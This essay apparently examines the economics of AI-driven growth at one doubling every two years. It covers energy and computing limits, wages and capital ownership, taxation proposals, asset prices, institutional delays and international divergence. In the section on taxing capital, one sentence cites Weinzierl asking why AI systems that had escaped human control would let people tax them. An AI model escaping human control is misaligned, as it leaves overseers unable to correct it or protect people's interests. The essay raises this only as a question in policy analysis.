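| 100 | Thin solar panels of Binder's design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium | 5 |
| 1,000 | The same panels would use up tin reserves and most copper reserves | 11 |
| 1,900 | Waste heat alone warms the Earth by 1°C | 13 |
| 6,000 | The panels would cover all land | 16 |
| 120,000 | Power use equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 25 |

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* gives an equation for the Earth's temperature that adds this waste heat to absorbed sunlight. With his numbers, the average temperature is 15°C today and would be about 63°C when waste heat equaled absorbed sunlight. After one more doubling, two years later, the oceans would be near boiling. In Murphy's own example, energy use grows 2.3% a year and takes a little over 400 years to reach that point.

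Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway. The supply of sunlight would then limit growth. Collecting all the energy the Sun gives off would allow growth to continue for about 90 years in total, but most of the equipment and most of the heat would have to be away from the Earth.

Solar power also has to reproduce itself quickly enough. A reader of Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* objected that the self-copying factories it describes might grow faster than solar power could, since a panel needs time to generate the energy used to make it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that a solar power industry using today's methods takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting all the goods it buys. An economy running on it could double about every 17 months, so the objection is correct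 but doesn't rule out growth at the pace of computing.

Binder also sketches a much lighter system, with panels that need to last only a year. The system and the factories that make it could double in about 16 days. This depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and material supply would become a problem within a few doublings. Some materials can be replaced, as when aluminium is used instead of copper in power lines. Oil is harder to replace with existing methods. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up nearly all of it, so the economy would have to switch to other fuels or to electricity after two doublings.

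### More output from each joule

The 25-year figure assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. In growth rates,

growth of energy use = growth of output − growth of output per unit of energy.

Murphy estimates that the world's output per unit of energy has risen by about 1% a year. If that continued while output doubled every two years, energy use would take 26 years, instead of 25, to match the rate at which Earth absorbs energy from sunlight.

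Energy efficiency has improved much faster in computing. For leading AI chips, it has risen by 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate it doubles every two years, so computing capacity could double in the same time with almost no increase in power use. AI's power use is rising steeply because its computing capacity has been growing far faster than that.

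Conventional chips can't keep getting more energy-efficient forever. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the least energy these chips could use to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. They conclude that efficiency could rise about 200-fold from 2023 levels, to 4.7 × 10^15 very simple (4-bit) operations per joule. That is between seven and eight doublings, which would take 15 years at the recent rate. The estimate is rough, since their range for the limit from switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

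Making everything the economy does 200 times more energy-efficient would add only 15 years to the 25, and most physical production has far less room to improve than that. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. Murphy notes that electric motors are 80–90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of their limit. An economy that grew by making more steel and vehicles would therefore reach the energy limit much sooner than one that grew by computing.

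Murphy thinks growth could not move for long into things that need hardly any energy, such as software and advice. If physical resources stopped growing while the economy kept doubling every two years, physical goods would fall from half the economy to 5% in under seven years, and to 0.5% in another seven. He finds it ludicrous that food and energy would become almost free while their supply was fixed, since one rich person could buy all of it.

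This is the weak-link argument again, with energy in place of human work. It holds if physical goods and other goods are poor substitutes for each other. If people had all the physical goods they wanted and could keep finding uses for better software, physical goods could become a much smaller share of the economy. But at 35% growth, it would take only a decade or two after reaching the energy limit to find out whether that share can fall far enough, compared with centuries at 2% growth.

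### How many doublings computing has left

The same figures give a limit for computing on Earth. Increasing its power use from 30 gigawatts to all 120,000 terawatts of absorbed sunlight would take 22 doublings and leave no sunlight for anything else, including plants. A 200-fold gain in efficiency adds nearly eight more, so computing capacity could double about 30 times with conventional chips. That would take 60 years at one doubling every two years, or 22 years at the recent pace of one every nine months.

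Reversible computers could go further. Because they never erase information, they could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantial changes to chips.

Quantum mechanics sets the ultimate limit on computing speed. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* starts from the result that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πℏ operations per second, where ℏ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by *E* = *mc*², so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Using all that energy would turn the computer into a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. Even at one error per ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take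 about as much power as the Sun produces.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is less extreme. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored a bit and the computer worked at the speed that electromagnetic forces allow, it could perform about 10^40 operations per second. An H100 performs around 2 × 10^15, so if it weighs roughly a kilogram, about 80 doublings remain, or 160 years at the pace of Moore's law. Quantum mechanics therefore won't prevent fast growth this century, and heat and energy will matter long before it does.

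Expansion into space would supply more of both, but it wouldn't allow steady exponential growth for long. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that processing power can't keep doubling at Moore's pace for more than 600 years, even for a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light. The volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years its annual growth rate is 3/*t*. After nine years the volume is already growing too slowly to double every two years, and after a century it is growing at 3% a year.

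Getting more value from each atom can't make up the difference indefinitely. Vinding quotes another of Hanson's calculations: if the economy kept doubling every 15 years, roughly its current rate, then after 3,000 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person's present standard of living. An economy that doubled every two years would reach that point in 400 years.

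## Wages, ownership and prices when wealth doubles every two years

An economy that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and about 1,000 times as large after twenty. World output is now roughly $15,000 per person. If output doubled every two years and the population held steady, that figure would reach $480,000 in ten years and over $15 million in twenty. At 2% annual growth, a 32-fold rise takes 173 years.

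These figures are averages, and most people live on wages. In an economy run by machines, wages could stay flat or fall while output soared.

### Why wages fall in one model and level off in the other

In both Hanson's and Restrepo's models, once machines can do a job, employers pay a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do it. The models differ on what happens to that cost.

In Hanson's model, wages fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, a $50,000 wage falls to about $1,560 in ten years and $49 in twenty. These wages are already adjusted for the prices of goods, so cheaper goods don't make up for the fall. Hanson notes that wages could drop below what a person needs to survive.

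In Restrepo's model, wages eventually stop changing and equal the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. In the earlier example with bread and wine, 100 people without computers make 50 units of each good. Output is 50, and each person earns 0.5. Once computers make both goods, one more unit of computing adds a quarter of a unit to output. A winemaker does work that would otherwise take four units of computing and so earns 1, twice the old wage, however many more computers the economy builds. The share of output paid in wages falls from half at a computing capacity of 400 to 3% at 12,800.

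The results differ because the models differ in how much an extra computer adds to output. In Hanson's model, computers need land and ordinary capital, which grow more slowly than the number of computers, so each new computer adds less than the last. In Restrepo's model, only work is scarce, so once computers can do all of it, each new computer adds the same amount.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as such workers did before AI. If their wages outside the zone were lower than the value of that output, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least their old wages. Some workers could still earn less than before, because the proof only covers workers as a group.

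It also compares full automation with having no AI at all, but today's workers already benefit from working alongside computers. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether these workers would gain from full automation. The example supports their doubt. If computers cannot make wine until year 8, total wages then fall at once from 400 to 100, though that is still twice what workers earned before computers.

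Jones sees the same pattern in real jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it, and he gives Uber drivers as an example of full automation.

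### When land and energy are scarce too

Restrepo's proof fails if production needs land or energy, because workers in the zone without AI would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Suppose workers receive $70 of every $100 of output and landowners receive $30. Machines then multiply the workforce tenfold, while labor, human and machine together, keeps its 70% share. Output rises to about $500, but each worker, human or machine, now adds only half as much. People's wages fall from $70 to $35, rents rise from $30 to $150, and the owners of the machines get the other $316.

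Restrepo replies that wages and rents combined must still rise, as they do here, from $100 to $185. He concludes that AI can't make people collectively worse off, because they own the land as well as their labour, but that doesn't help a worker who rents.

The effect would be much weaker if natural resources kept their present share of income, about 5%. Wages would then fall by about 30% if the workforce grew a thousandfold over twenty years, which might not cancel the earlier gains from AI. The fall would be larger if other inputs were poor substitutes for land and energy, because the share of income going to those scarce resources would rise.

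### Labour's shrinking share

US workers now receive about 53% of business output. If their total pay stayed the same while output doubled every two years, that share would fall below 2% within ten years.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) argues that labor's share of income would fall to near zero only in an extreme case. Capital would have to keep growing without limit and always earn enough to make further saving worthwhile. A shortage of land could stop that growth, and so could rapid progress, because investors demand a higher return on a machine they expect to be obsolete soon. Capital's share might rise to 70% or 80% and then stop.

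This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will reach such a state. But if output doubles every two years because machines build more machines, capital is growing as Albrecht's condition requires for as long as the doubling lasts. He also says that labour would become worthless if machines were a perfect substitute for it. Restrepo's model is a counterexample, because people in it still earn a wage even though computers can replace them completely.

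### Owners and wage earners

The formula used earlier for interest rates also gives the return on capital. If people discount the future by 5% a year, owners in an economy that doubles every two years earn about 40% a year with continuous compounding, or 49% compounded annually. An owner can spend 5% of a holding each year while the rest grows as fast as the economy.

| | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
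|---|---|---|---|
| Wage, if it levels off as in Restrepo's model | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Wage, if it falls with the price of computers | $50,000 | $1,560 | $49 |
| Yearly spending from $100,000 of shares | $5,000 | $160,000 | $5.1 million |
| Yearly spending from $1,000 of shares | $50 | $1,600 | $51,000 |

After twenty years, even $1,000 of shares would support an income of $51,000, so owning some capital at the start would matter far more than how much a person earns. Hanson similarly argues that people as a whole could grow rich while wages collapsed if they kept a fixed share of all capital.

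Many people own nothing that would grow this way. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of US households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that US households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half have about half their wealth in property, typically ordinary homes that would gain little from automation.

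Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If large investors earned 40% a year and small ones 30%, a dollar invested by a large investor would be worth more than four times as much after twenty years as a dollar invested by a small one.

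In the past, rapid accumulation of capital raised wages and lowered returns, which limited this kind of inequality. Under full automation, accumulation would no longer have these effects. Poor countries also could not catch up by importing machines for their underused workers to operate. Natural resources would help some of them, but if resources earn 5% of world income, the poorest countries would receive only that 5% from them even if they owned them all.

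### Proposals for sharing the wealth

Preventing poverty would be easy if governments could tax the new wealth. If a tax took 1% of world output and half the revenue were wasted, the rest would still provide $2,400 a year per person after ten years and about $77,000 after twenty. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues more generally that even very inefficient transfers work when growth is explosive. But people who lost their wages in the first few years would need help before the economy had grown that much.

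Restrepo mentions two ways to share the income. One is a universal income paid for by redistributing the gains. The other is to treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute what it earns. But unlike land, computers have to be built. If the public took all the returns from private data centres, investors would stop building them, and the state would have to pay for new ones itself.

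*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying mainly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. Taxes on wages would raise less revenue as labour's share of income fell. A steady consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. To avoid discouraging saving, the paper would also tax AI services sold to consumers before taxing chips and robots.

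Fast growth would make it harder to rely on consumption taxes. By one estimate, raising all current US tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%, given that consumption is two-thirds of income. In Hanson's fast economy, consumption is only about 30% of output, and the same calculation gives a rate of 83%. A much richer government could manage with a smaller share of output, but taking a smaller share would leave most of the inequality in place.

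If AI systems eventually owned the capital and spent little on anything people consume, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital a year. If people value an extra dollar only a quarter as much when they are twice as rich, the formula gives 11% a year when capital earns 20%, and about 20% a year when it earns 49%. The rate rises because faster growth gives these people less reason to put off consumption. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them.

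Trammell and Patel would tax capital progressively much sooner, and large inheritances most of all. They accept two serious drawbacks, the first of which is slower growth. Suppose governments took 5% of all capital each year and gave it to people who spent it. If growth came entirely from reinvested returns, the growth rate would fall from 35% a year to 30%. After twenty years the economy would be 63% smaller than without the tax, though still about 380 times as large as today.

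The second drawback is capital flight. Suppose an investor with equal holdings in two countries starts putting all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5% return, or after one year at 49%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* takes the same view and proposes a worldwide tax on profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies.

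Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers, who earn less when they have fewer machines to work with. This is a strong argument while production still needs both people and machines. It no longer applies once wages depend only on the computing needed to replace a worker, because in Restrepo's model having fewer computers doesn't lower that wage. The best time to introduce such a tax would therefore depend on how far automation had gone.

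Taxes on land avoid both problems, since nobody can move land abroad or decide to make less of it. Trammell and Patel say land taxes couldn't contain inequality, because they can't raise more than the 5% or so of income that natural resources earn. But after ten years of such growth, 5% of output would be worth 1.6 times the world's entire output today, so land taxes could end poverty even if they took almost nothing from the richest owners.

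Giving people capital early would be cheaper than supporting them later. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public investment funds and "Universal Basic Capital", under which everyone owns shares in AI companies. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn ordinary returns, and if it transforms the economy, they gain value as wages fall. But some people would sell their shares, and anyone living on a wage set by competition with machines would find it hard to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how much of their capital people can spend.

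Weinzierl doubts that a large universal income would help people adjust to losing their careers. He would rather subsidise work, including work that pays little today but means a lot to the people who do it. He also defends capital taxes, arguing that people are more likely to accept an economic system if the people who gain most pay into it.

### What gets cheap and what gets dear

Anything machines can make without scarce materials would become cheap compared with average income. Things in fixed supply would become expensive. If people kept spending the same share of their income on beachfront land, its price would double every two years along with the economy, and the extra spending would buy no more land. Prices of status goods, such as original paintings or front-row seats, would rise for the same reason.

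Ordinary houses would probably fall in price. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median US home, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people and, often, jobs. Robots could put up better buildings cheaply, and fewer people would need to live near work.

Services provided by people could become either easier to afford or much more expensive. If human wages level off, as in Restrepo's model, an hour with a human tutor would cost the same as now, and people with growing investments could afford many more hours. If customers insist on having people provide some services and always spend 5% of their income on them, the price would instead double every two years, and a $50 haircut would cost $1,600 in ten years. Hanson allows for this second case, in which wages rise with the economy.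 If labour's share of income first dropped from 53% to 5%, wages would take almost seven years to return to their current level.

The Baumol effect is the shift of spending towards services that are hard to speed up (Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). This shift would continue only towards services that customers wouldn't accept from a machine.

### Debts, pensions and houses when returns are near 50%

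A jump in returns from a few per cent to almost 50% a year would change the value of nearly everything people own. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain, an asset's price is the present value of its future income, so interest rates affect every asset. If an asset's income grows steadily,

price = yearly income / (return − growth of that income).

A house that earns $20,000 a year in rent is worth $400,000 if investors want a 5% return and rents are flat. If investors want 40% instead, it is worth $50,000. But if rents also grow at 35% a year, the growth offsets the higher required return, and the house is still worth $400,000, with its price doubling every two years. An ordinary home would be closer to the flat case, and a famous beach closer to the growing one. The same calculation applies to shares, so a company whose profits grew more slowly than the economy could fall in value even while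 its profits rose rapidly.

People with old fixed-rate debts would gain if they had other money to invest. A $300,000 mortgage at 6% over 30 years costs about $21,600 a year, and someone earning 40% on investments could cover every payment by investing about $54,000 today. A borrower living on a flat wage would find the mortgage as hard to pay as before, and might owe six times what the house was worth.

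Lenders would lose what borrowers gained. An inflation-protected 30-year bond paying 2.5% would fall to about six cents on the dollar. Banks would be in trouble too, since they would still earn 6% on old mortgages but might have to pay close to 40% on deposits to keep their depositors.

Fixed pensions would be easy to pay but worth little compared with other incomes. To pay someone $10,000 a year for 20 years, a fund needs about $157,000 if it earns 2.5% and $25,000 if it earns 40%. The fund would be in difficulty only if it had to sell old bonds at their new, lower prices. A pensioner on a fixed $30,000 a year has twice the world's average income per person today, but in ten years would have a sixteenth of the average at that time.

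Harford expects even 7% annual growth to solve most governments' debt problems. If output doubled every two years, a debt equal to a year's output, with interest fixed at 2.5%, would shrink to 4% of output in ten years. Governments that had to refinance at the new rates would not get this relief. With interest at 40% and growth at 35%, for example, their debts would rise faster than output unless they ran budget surpluses before interest payments.

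High returns would also discourage projects that pay off slowly. A dam or railway whose earnings didn't grow would have to pay for itself in two and a half years. A promise of $1 million in 30 years would be worth about $7 today. Projects whose benefits grew with the economy would be much less affected. If people would pay twice as much to visit an old forest when they were twice as rich, protecting it for 30 years could make as much sense at 35% growth as it does now.

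These calculations assume that safe investments pay as much as risky ones, but high returns on machines needn't mean high returns for cautious savers. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Old government bonds would then keep their value, and the gap between people with shares and people with savings accounts would be even wider. However, growth in this model is much slower than a doubling every two years.

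### How much better off people would be

Output could rise 32-fold in ten years without making people nearly 32 times better off. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With incomes doubling every two years, people would gain as much well-being in two years as they do in 35 years at present growth.

If an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the first doubling of income brings half of all the improvement that more money could ever bring, and five doublings bring 97%. People whose incomes kept up with growth would reach five doublings in ten years, and further growth would hardly matter to them.

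The distribution matters even more. Suppose ten people start with equal incomes, their combined income rises 32-fold, and one of them gets the entire increase. On the more generous assumption, that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their well-being, the total gain in well-being is only as large as if everyone's income had risen by 78%.

People also buy some things to keep up with others. If every household bought a fancier car to impress its neighbours, real output would rise but nobody's rank would improve. Output also doesn't count the gain from more free time. In one variant of Hanson's model, people choose their own hours and work less once their wages are negligible compared with their income from capital.

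Even the 32-fold figure would depend on how statisticians compared prices. Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on haircuts. Over ten years they get 1,024 times as much computing and the same number of haircuts, and they still spend half on each. Output has grown 512-fold when measured at the old prices, which count the extra computing at its original high price, but it has only doubled at the new prices, because computing is now almost free. Statisticians usually compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two, which is 32.

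New goods have no old prices to compare. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economists treat growth as one thing, when part of it is new and better goods. A cure for dementia would be worth more to many families than any amount of extra computing, yet its sales could be a tiny part of output if machines made it cheaply. The prospect of such goods could also lower interest rates, because even people who expected to be rich would have a reason to save for something they couldn't buy yet.

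## Institutions, power and daily life at that speed

At 2% growth, output takes about 70 years to quadruple, and Americans elect a president 17 times in that time. If output doubled every two years, it would quadruple within one presidential term. Some effects would come from the pace of growth rather than the added wealth, because childhoods, elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now.

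### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that growth has jumped before and could jump again. He divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Once people farmed, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. A third jump of similar size, he writes, would bring a doubling every week to a month. A doubling every two years would be a much smaller jump, to seven or eight times the industrial rate.

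The estimate doesn't quite match those figures. The earlier jumps were about 250-fold and 60-fold, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. A range of a week to a month fits a starting doubling time of about six years, which comes from one of two curves that Hanson (1998) fitted to world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The simpler curve adds the eras' growth together and, when extended, gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. His preferred curve also allows for one era's growth helping or displacing another's, and it gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

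The more precise estimate comes from Hanson's preferred curve, which has the worse record. When Hanson fitted both curves to data up to 1900, his preferred curve predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century and the simpler one predicted 35-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. His preferred curve also has the industrial economy speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, with the midpoint of the change in 2020, which has not happened. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists a doubling of world output in the 15 years to 1975, another in the 20 years to 1995, and one since then that took longer.

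Two or three jumps are also a tiny sample, and the early records are poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced a well-known set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He was testing a rival theory, that growth rises smoothly with the size of the world economy, and found little support for that either. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

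Two replies to Garfinkel differ on whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps, but neither gives a good reason to expect one particular doubling time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, prefers smooth acceleration because a theory of three eras has more adjustable numbers and still fits the data after 1500 badly. David Roodman, who built a statistical model of long-run growth, is open to jumps, but he notes that no simple theory explains them and that Hanson's logic would lead to yet another jump within days, with doublings every few seconds.

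If another jump did come, governments might have little warning. Hanson estimates that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, after adjusting for the faster growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. An era of two-year doublings would also be short. Even if it lasted for twenty doublings, more than any era so far, it would be over in 40 years, and physical limits could end it sooner.

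### Procedures that take a fixed time

Much of government runs on schedules that don't depend on the economy. The table shows how much output would grow over the course of some of these schedules.

| Procedure | Length | Output multiplies by, at 2% growth | Output multiplies by, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug regulator's target for reviewing a standard application | 10 months | 1.02 | 1.3 |
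| One US Congress, after which unpassed bills lapse | 2 years | 1.04 | 2 |
| A lawsuit that takes three years with appeals | 3 years | 1.06 | 2.8 |
| A US presidential term | 4 years | 1.08 | 4 |
| Time between US censuses | 10 years | 1.2 | 32 |
| School from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | 1.3 | 91 |
| UN Law of the Sea treaty, from the start of talks to entry into force | 21 years | 1.5 | 1,450 |

Some of the problems would be simple to solve. If a government set its spending at 20% of output at the start of a year, that sum would be 14% of output by the end. A fixed fine would shrink 32-fold in ten years relative to the revenue of a company that grew with the economy. Lawmakers could set such amounts as shares of output or revenue instead of in dollars, but they would need fresh statistics, because output figures three months old would be 8% too low.

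Delay is harder to fix. Suppose pollution grows with output, and a law to control it takes four years to pass and enforce. The law then has to cut pollution per unit of output by 75% to bring pollution back to its original level, compared with 8% at today's growth rate. Waiting would also cost investors more. If they can earn 49% a year elsewhere, compounded annually, a two-year wait for a permit means a project has to pay 2.2 times as much to be worth starting. At a 5% return, the same wait adds about 10%. Companies would have a strong reason to fight permit rules, or to build where permits are issued faster.

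Fast growth and the high returns that come with it are enough to cause these effects. Lawmakers might also face many new questions, depending on how the economy grows. In Binder's calculations, industry doubles every year or two without any new inventions. Officials would then have far more factories to inspect, but of kinds they already understood.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably speed up invention too, producing a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

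Their argument uses the finding by Bloom and colleagues that ideas get harder to find. On their figures, 4% annual growth in research effort has produced 1.25% growth in productivity. For technology to advance ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold. They conservatively assume that once AI matched human researchers, research effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

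Experiments could use up most of that margin, even though it looks huge. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a version in which additional researchers find less and less to do while they wait for results. Even a ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only 13 times as fast, without accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is less clear under these assumptions. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

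They imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years to show how tenfold acceleration would affect decisions. In this compressed history, the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual crisis, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

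Problems arise when technology speeds up but people don't, since nothing would really change if everything sped up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through the last century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Rules can delay decisions further. In 2020, US regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce the meeting at least 15 days ahead.

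### Keeping control of faster systems

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, distinguishes two ways people can fall behind machines. A cybernetic gap opens when a system changes faster than its controllers can follow and correct it, and an ethical gap when it changes faster than people can decide what they want from it. Better instruments and automatic controls can narrow the cybernetic gap but do little about the ethical one.

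A slow controller can be worse than none. Someone who steers a boat with a long delay keeps correcting for where it was, so the boat swings from side to side. Law is partly protected from this because it works in layers, with slow-changing constitutions beneath faster-changing laws, policies and customs. Sandberg worries that the layers could become disconnected from each other. He suggests that this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators didn't understand the new products that banks were trading.

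Some government functions could run at machine speed. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. They react quickly enough, but only to events that someone specified in advance. Computers could also make routine decisions that follow clear rules, such as whether to grant many kinds of permit. Sandberg warns that governments might come to favour work that computers do well over slower work that needs judgement, and that citizens might not accept decisions they couldn't understand.

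Governments could also slow automation, and voters might insist that they do. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, describes how striking US dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment and Senator Josh Hawley called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a "massive fight" over such changes. He also observes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao came to power after periods of exceptionally rapid change. But 1930s Germany also had mass unemployment, which a growing economy would have only if machines replaced workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a related danger he considers unlikely, that AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

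A country that slowed its growth alone would take a risk. Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that when one country stopped growing in the past, others eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. If economies doubled every two years, rivals could gain that much strength within a few elections.

### Starting ten years late

Suppose two countries have equal economies. One starts doubling its output every two years, while the other stands still for ten years before doing the same. By then the leader's economy is 32 times as large, so it could match the latecomer's entire output by spending about 3% of its own, on weapons or anything else. If the latecomer had grown at 2% a year while it waited, the leader's economy would still be 26 times as large. In a world of 2% growth, standing still for ten years would leave a country only 18% smaller than the other.

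The ratio stays at 32 as long as both countries double every two years, but a small difference in growth would soon change it. If the latecomer doubled every two and a half years instead, the ratio would double every decade.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a case in which the gap between countries widens without any difference in policy or skill. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger country grows faster. Suppose one country is twice the size of another, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the larger one starts out growing 35% a year. After two years it is more than four times the size of the other. The gap widens this way only under the accelerating growth discussed earlier, not under steady doubling.

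Even steady doubling could concentrate power quickly if only one country managed it. If other economies kept growing at 2%, a country with a quarter of world output would pass half in a little over three years and 90% in ten.

Trade makes this less likely. If the other countries trade with one another, together they can grow as fast as one large country, so Forethought thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind. No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. In the essay's example, a sudden end to trade cuts a country's output to a third. If output doubled every two years, the country would need just over three years to recover, and some governments might accept that delay in exchange for dominance.

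The stronger counterargument is that other countries could copy the technology. Companies would want to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. An American AI system could show German workers how to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots and much of the knowledge in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

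But copying would have to be much faster than it is today. When output doubles every two years, a country that is always two years behind has an economy half the size of the leader's, and one that is five years behind has less than a fifth. To stay within 18% of the leader, a country could be no more than seven months behind. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version argues that spying and leaks would still happen at human speed while the leader's technology advanced much faster. This is a good objection to copying by spies, but a weaker one to copying by AI systems that can study a rival's products themselves.

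*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, simulates such competition. The simulations gave one bloc a head start of three months to two years and varied how easily its rival could copy, invest and deploy AI. The rivals converged in about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusted.

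These percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. In some runs, he assumed that a lead in AI technology makes itself larger. He drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs included it from the start, and those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The simulation is more useful for showing when a follower could still respond. In runs that were heading for a hundredfold gap, he let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and other hardware once the gap was fivefold. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the runs without the self-reinforcing effect, but in only 6% of those with it. In the example of the two countries, a fivefold gap takes less than five years to appear.

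A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines one with a nine-month lead in AI and $1 trillion of factories and equipment, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's before the lead ran out. If it doubled every two years, overtaking would take 17 years, assuming the rest of the world's capital didn't grow.

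Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own leading AI could permanently lose the ability to compete. A late start alone wouldn't cause this if growth stopped at a physical limit on Earth, because a country ten years behind would reach the same limit ten years later. But the leader could keep its advantage by using those ten years to claim energy and materials in space.

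### Living in a machine economy

If the stock of buildings, roads and machines doubled every two years along with output, half of it would be less than two years old, and 97% would be less than ten. But most of the new construction could be data centres and factories far from any town, so the streets where people live might look much as they do now.

Hanson expects the first machines able to do most jobs to be computer simulations of human brains. Some would work entirely in virtual offices, while others would have bodies a few millimetres tall, with billions living in the volume of a skyscraper at rents few people could afford. Most of what he describes depends on what the machines are like rather than on how fast the economy grows.

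| What Hanson expects | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| People live comfortably on their capital | Fast growth, and courts that still protect human property |
| Goods are made near their buyers | Doublings every few weeks |
| Decisions are quick, and human committees lose influence | Machines that think much faster than people |
| Workers crowd into very dense cities | Fast minds in tiny bodies |
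| Most workers are copies of a few docile minds | Minds that are cheap to copy, and owners who choose the most obedient |
| Machine workers gossip, fall in love and make art | Simulations of human brains |

The case for local production depends heavily on the growth rate. If investors can earn 49% a year, a month at sea costs about 3% of a cargo's value, which most trade could bear. If the economy doubled every month, the same voyage would cost about half the cargo's value.

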